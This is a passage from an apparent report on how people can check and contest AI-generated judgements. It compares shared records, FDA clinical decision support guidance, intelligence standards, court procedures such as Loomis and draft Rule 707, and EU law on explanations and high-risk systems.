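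The public web tool from Banyas and colleagues is a prototype of this kind of comparison. Users can put one topic to several models under two to ten invented profiles and see how similar the answers are. The tool measures similarity more crudely than the main experiment, and it uses invented profiles instead of the user's own history.

A replayable log records the model version, the question, the personal context, the retrieved passages and the answer. Monitoring products for developers already store much of this, but patients and litigants usually can't open it. The log has to keep the original answer because the same request may produce a different one later. *Same Illness, Different Voice* published its AI-written retellings because the company that hosts the model can change it. Research teams use such records to repeat experiments, but there seems to be no trial of whether they help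 people resolve disputes over AI answers.

The last design sends corrections to all users. GitHub's database of security advisories already works this way. Anyone can propose a change, and once a reviewer accepts it, every reader gets the new version. For AI answers, this is still largely a proposal. If a patient corrects a chatbot today, the correction may go into that patient's memory file and never reach a doctor who asked about the same scan. Developers would need to test how quickly a correction reaches everyone who saw the old answer and how often reviewers accept wrong corrections.

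### When everyone shares the same mistake

A shared record can give everyone the same wrong answer. If 1,000 people ask an AI system a question that it answers wrongly 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 50 people get a wrong answer. Some of them may discover the error by comparing answers with the other 950. If all 1,000 rely on one record, there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that everyone is. The average number of people misled is 50 either way, but with one record nobody can discover the error by comparing answers, because all the answers are the same.

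Personalised answers offer less protection than this example suggests, because they usually come from the same model and can repeat its mistakes. A mistake in a single shared answer is also easier to correct. If each of the 1,000 readers has an independent 1% chance of noticing it, somebody almost certainly will, and one correction fixes it for everyone. With separate answers, each of the 50 misled people has to notice the error alone, and on average fewer than one will.

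That calculation fails if people stop checking because they assume others have checked, or if the record leaves out the evidence that would expose the error. A hospital can reduce both risks by having another radiologist grade some of the X-rays without seeing the recorded grade. It can also keep minority opinions in the record, as the knee example does, so that people who share the evidence can still reach different conclusions.

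Corrections can introduce new errors, as some updates to the US vulnerability database did. A shared record should therefore keep both the old and new versions, with the reason for the change, so that a later reader can reverse it.

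## Rules on what must be shown, and to whom

Most developers can decide whether to give users a shared record. In some settings, though, laws and official standards set out what evidence must accompany a judgement and who may see it. These rules help show what institutions accept as a sufficient check, although an accepted check may still miss errors.

### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

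1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't primarily rely on them.

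FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on these conditions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the version of 29 January, which replaced one from 6 January. For the fourth condition, FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure, illustrated here with a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patients | Helps kidney specialists plan long-term treatment |
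| Inputs and the quality they need | Diagnosis, recent laboratory results and age |
| How developers built and tested the tool | The guideline it follows, with its date, and the studies behind it |
| Facts about this patient, including gaps | The guideline criteria the patient meets, and a missing potassium result |

The FDA recommends plain-language explanations, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overloading the doctor. A developer may meet the legal condition in another way.

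One of FDA's examples is a tool that uses a woman's medical record and latest mammography report to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctor knows the tool's purpose and has time to think, but can't see exactly which information it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables mattered most. FDA therefore classifies the tool as a device.

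A developer can still sell software that fails one of the exemption's conditions, but FDA can then require evidence that the software is safe and effective. The exemption sets no minimum accuracy. A mediocre tool that draws on accepted sources could qualify if its developer clearly reported the weak results, even though a more accurate tool would be excluded if its developer did not disclose the key variables.

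Software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth condition no matter how much it discloses, because FDA thinks the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice, and because people rely on automated advice more when they have to act quickly. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same tool predicted trouble in the next 24 hours, and it also treats sepsis alarms as devices.

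FDA's 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under the third condition, and the revised guidance moved it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the move leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged and that "time critical" is still undefined. A developer can't be sure whether the term covers a decision a doctor must make by the end of a shift.

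Software that reads X-rays, scans or skin photographs fails the first condition, even if the doctor can easily look at the same image, because the condition depends on the type of input. A tool can use a radiologist's written report of low bone density to suggest follow-up, but a tool that measures the density from the scan is a device. Similarly, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while frequent readings from a glucose monitor count as a pattern.

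The FDA notes that it has regulated software that analyses medical images as a device for many years. One plausible reason to treat images differently from written reports is that a radiologist has already taken responsibility for the finding in a report. Software that reads a scan makes the finding itself, and a description of its inputs wouldn't reveal that it had overlooked a tumour.

The fourth condition is about what the software is intended to let doctors do. Developers don't normally have to prove that doctors catch its mistakes, although the FDA says some may need usability tests. In Chanda's study, physicians could read the passages behind each answer but still gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

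### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts follow two directives that the Director of National Intelligence issued in January 2015. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 sets standards for analysis, and ICD 206 covers how to cite sources. The directives bind intelligence agencies but not private companies' security teams.

Under ICD 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate reported information from their own assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. They must also use terms for likelihood with fixed meanings, which addresses the problem that Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility":

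| Term | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has never seen the coin may also say 50%, but with low confidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse "high confidence" with "very likely".

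The distinction is just as useful for AI outputs. If a tool reports a 70% chance that an intruder entered a network, it has given only a likelihood. The analyst also needs to know whether the estimate comes from complete logs or from one log with a two-hour gap.

An agency that gives terms such as "likely" fixed probability ranges can check its judgements as a group. If "likely" means 55 to 80%, then roughly 55 to 80 of every 100 events its analysts called "likely" should have happened.

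ICD 206 requires analysts to cite the sources behind their significant judgements in endnotes and to describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as whether an informant saw the event or has a motive to lie. Analysts can add a summary of how strong the sources are as a whole and which ones matter most. This information helps readers find weak evidence, but only if they have the clearance to open the cited reports. Under ICD 203, analysts should be as accurate as they can, but neither directive sets a maximum error rate.

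### Evidence that the affected person cannot see

When a government uses secret intelligence against someone, showing them the evidence could expose an informant, so courts have developed procedures in which other people examine the evidence on that person's behalf.

In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation on national security grounds had no adequate way to challenge the case against him. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, whose judges can examine secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate also sees this evidence and argues for the person in closed hearings. In 2013 Parliament extended similar procedures to other civil cases.

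Once special advocates have seen the secret material, they can't discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court permits it. Suppose an AI system flags a man because his phone travelled with a known suspect's phone. The special advocate can check the time stamps and ask how often such matches are wrong. Only the man knows that he lent his phone to his cousin that week, and he may never learn that the phone matters.

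In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited this secrecy in a case about control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It held that the government must tell suspects enough about the allegations for them to give their special advocate effective instructions. Courts don't require this much disclosure in every kind of case.

In American criminal courts, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge examine classified material privately and allow prosecutors to replace it with a summary. If the defence would otherwise use the material at trial, the summary must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. As a rule, prosecutors can't ask a jury to convict on evidence that the defendant hasn't seen.

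In the British procedure, the government, the judge and the special advocate all see the evidence, while the affected person gets a summary that the government has written for them. The judge can check whether the summary is fair, which is better than no outside check. But the judge can't supply information that only the excluded person has, so an error can survive even if everyone in the closed hearing is careful.

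### A sentence and a secret formula

Trade secrets can limit the evidence too. Eric Loomis was arrested in Wisconsin in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when refusing probation.

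In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores used in his sentencing because the developer kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the information about himself that went into the tool and that the trial judge had independent reasons for the sentence.

Loomis could have corrected the record if it had listed someone else's conviction, but he had no way to find out whether the formula gave too much weight to age. Even the full formula wouldn't have shown whether people with high scores were arrested more often in Wisconsin, because checking that requires data on outcomes.

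The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be, and a score can't be the deciding factor. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that:

- the developer does not disclose how it calculates them;
- they describe groups and can't identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- some studies have questioned whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
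- nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population;
- the tool needs regular monitoring and updating.

These warnings identify what is unknown about the tool but don't require anyone to investigate it. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool locally has a reason for caution but can't tell how much to discount the score.

### An explanation for a refused phone contract

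A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month. It based the refusal on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

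On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case (C-203/22) that the company must explain, concisely and understandably, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell an applicant that their score would have been high enough if they had lived at the same address for two more years.

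If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person can see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. Loomis had no comparable right to make the developer show its formula to a judge.

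An explanation of this kind can expose a wrong address or an implausible rule, but it can't show whether people with short address histories repay less often, because that depends on other borrowers' records. The right also covers only decisions that rely heavily enough on automation. If a doctor considers an AI's grade and then makes a genuine decision of their own, the right may not apply.

### Machine evidence without an expert

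In American courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side that calls an expert witness to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. If the expert used AI, the court can already examine the AI under this rule.

The test may not apply if nobody offers the output as expert testimony. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No evidence rule squarely prevents this. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the similar example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works.

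The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple instruments such as thermometers, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could make location data and surveillance footage harder to use. Other critics feared that the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy litigants.

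In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover only AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The side offering the output would have to show that it meets the same reliability requirements as expert testimony and give the other side reasonable notice. The offering side would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

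The committee's explanatory note suggests what judges should examine:

| Question for the court | Example for a facial recognition match |
|---|---|
| Do the training data represent the people in this case? | Faces of the defendant's age and ethnicity |
| Did tests resemble this case? | Blurred street video instead of passport photographs |
| Can someone reproduce or audit the output? | The original image, settings and software version |
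| Can independent evaluators and the other side test the system? | A research licence that a defence expert can obtain |
| Does the other side know how it works? | The kind of information a human expert would disclose |

When nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises courts to reject the evidence in most cases. But under the draft rule, an expert can make up for the missing explanation by describing the system's training and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The FDA exemption works almost in reverse, since a full explanation can spare the developer from having to submit evidence of accuracy to FDA.

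A low error rate is meaningful only if the answers used to measure it are reliable. Researchers can test facial recognition with photographs of people whose identity they know. AI lie detection is much harder to validate, because researchers often don't know which witnesses lied.

Bellin looks to the rule against hearsay for a solution. That rule generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. The committee thinks it probably doesn't apply to AI, because the rule's remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which a lawyer can't do with an AI. Under the committee's own approach, a jury may trust the output too much once a judge admits it, so the note suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes.

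Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

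The rule probably wouldn't have helped Loomis even if it had existed in Wisconsin in 2013, because the federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, don't apply at sentencing.

The committee has separately drafted a rule for deepfakes, fabricated recordings that look real. A party who challenges a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it fake. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because few judges have faced such a challenge. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had handled one. It also quotes Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, who doubts that there will be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future. If she is right, the parties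 could have no reliable way to establish whether an event shown in a video took place.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI medical devices, tools that assess people's credit, certain police tools, and systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security or defence.

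| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and examine how people labelled them | Mainly the developer, with documentation for authorities |
| 12 | Record events automatically in logs | The developer and the organisation using the system, and authorities on request |
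| 13 | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | The organisation using the system |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | The organisation using the system |
| 26 | Tell people when certain systems make or assist decisions about them | The affected person |
| 86 | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of certain decisions | The affected person, on request |

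The Act requires both performance and disclosure, but the "appropriate" level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose. A hospital can therefore receive a declared accuracy figure that depends heavily on the labels, as earlier examples showed. The Article 10 duty to examine labelling is more useful for detecting that dependence, but the hospital has no general right to see the developer's full technical file.

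The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Someone who questions a decision a year later may find that the log no longer exists.

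Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based on AI systems for uses listed in one annex to the Act, such as credit scoring. It does not generally cover AI medical devices, which the Act regulates through a different annex. If an AI grades a patient's scan, the patient may therefore have to rely on medical law or the GDPR for an explanation.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in another chapter, but it applies only to listed high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a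 chatbot.

### Who can check, and when

The rules give the evidence to different people, often at a stage when others can no longer use it:

| Rule | Who can inspect the evidence | When | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | The health professional | Before each decision | Disclosure |
| ICD 203 and 206 | Officials with clearance | When they read the report | Disclosure of sources and uncertainty |
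| British closed hearings | Judge and special advocate | During the case | Enough evidence to satisfy the court |
| *Loomis* | Defendant and judge, but not the formula | Before sentencing | Accurate inputs and warnings |
| C-203/22 | Affected person, with a court or authority for disputed secrets | After the decision | Explanation |
| Draft Rule 707 | Judge and opposing side | Normally before trial | Proof of reliability |
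| EU AI Act | Mostly developers, users and authorities | Before and during use | Appropriate accuracy and disclosure |

Timing affects what a check can achieve. A doctor who finds an out-of-date guideline before prescribing can still choose another drug. A customer who learns why a company refused them a phone contract may correct the record for next time, but has already gone without the phone. Draft Rule 707 requires notice because testing an AI system can take longer than a trial allows.

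The first row of the table does not include patients. FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or carers as a device, so the exemption relies on a professional to check the evidence for them. This is reasonable when the evidence is a statistical study, but the patient may be the only person who knows that an allergy listed in their record is a mistake.

### Testing validity first

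Proof of accuracy and disclosure can both leave open whether a system measures the right thing. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that regulators should make institutions justify the step from data to a claim about a person, and from that claim to a decision. They would test three kinds of validity:

| Kind | Question | Example of a failure |
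|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the output mean what the institution says it means? | An employer treats a prediction of who will leave a job as a measure of diligence |
| Internal | Does the evidence support the relationship that the institution claims? | Better schooling explains part of a link between test scores and ability |
| External | Does the result hold for these people and this setting? | A court uses a tool that nobody has validated locally |

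They use a standard formula to show how a missing variable can mislead. Suppose university performance depends on a test score, with a weight of *β*₁, and on the quality of a student's schooling, with a weight of *β*₂. If a model leaves out schooling, the weight it gives the test score becomes:

*b*₁ = *β*₁ + *β*₂ × covariance(score, schooling) / variance(score)

Suppose the true weights are 0.3 for the test and 0.4 for schooling, and each extra point on the test goes with half a point of better schooling on average. The model then gives the test a weight of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, two-fifths of which comes from schooling. The model may still predict performance well, because students from good schools often do well at university. But an admissions office that treats the score as a measure of capacity to learn would penalise students for having attended a poor school.

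The required evidence therefore depends on the claim. The office could use the model to predict grades under present conditions, but it would need further evidence to claim that an applicant is less able. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a prediction can be useful even if it isn't based on a cause. A symptom, for instance, can help diagnose the disease that produced it.

Some gaps in the evidence can't be closed with more data of the same kind. Mukundan and colleagues would then ask whether the decision is justified across the whole range of possible answers. In the earlier bail example, the records showed only that between 8% and 38% of defendants would have missed court if judges had released everyone. A court that would accept any rate below 40% could release them all without knowing the exact figure, but if its limit were 20%, the records couldn't justify that policy.

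Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution write a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim, setting out its evidence, assumptions and limits. Independent reviewers would examine it. If the evidence were too weak, the institution might have to narrow the system's use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. The legal basis for the proposal is *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 ruling in which India's Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy. They extend that ruling from the collection of personal information to the conclusions that institutions draw from it.

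Parts of this proposal already exist. Mukundan and colleagues point out that Article 10 of the AI Act covers assumptions about what data measure, and that voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes the same three kinds of validity. The note to draft Rule 707 similarly covers whether tests resembled the case before the court. The proposal would tie such questions to the exact claim behind a decision and specify what happens if the answers are unsatisfactory.

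Reviewers may disagree about validity as much as experts disagree about labels. Mukundan and colleagues consider detecting referable diabetic retinopathy from eye photographs a good example of construct validity, because the disease causes visible changes in the retina. But Rovai and Rovai compared guidelines and showed that "referable" can mean different things in England and in the ICO text. A Validity Case would have to name the guideline, and reviewers would have to decide whether it suits the clinic.

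The extra work might also be excessive for low-stakes tools, and an institution could write a polished document without changing its decisions. No trial seems to have tested whether a Validity Case prevents mistakes. Still, it makes sense to examine validity before demanding a more precise accuracy figure, because a larger study of rearrests, for example, would miss the same crimes that police never recorded.
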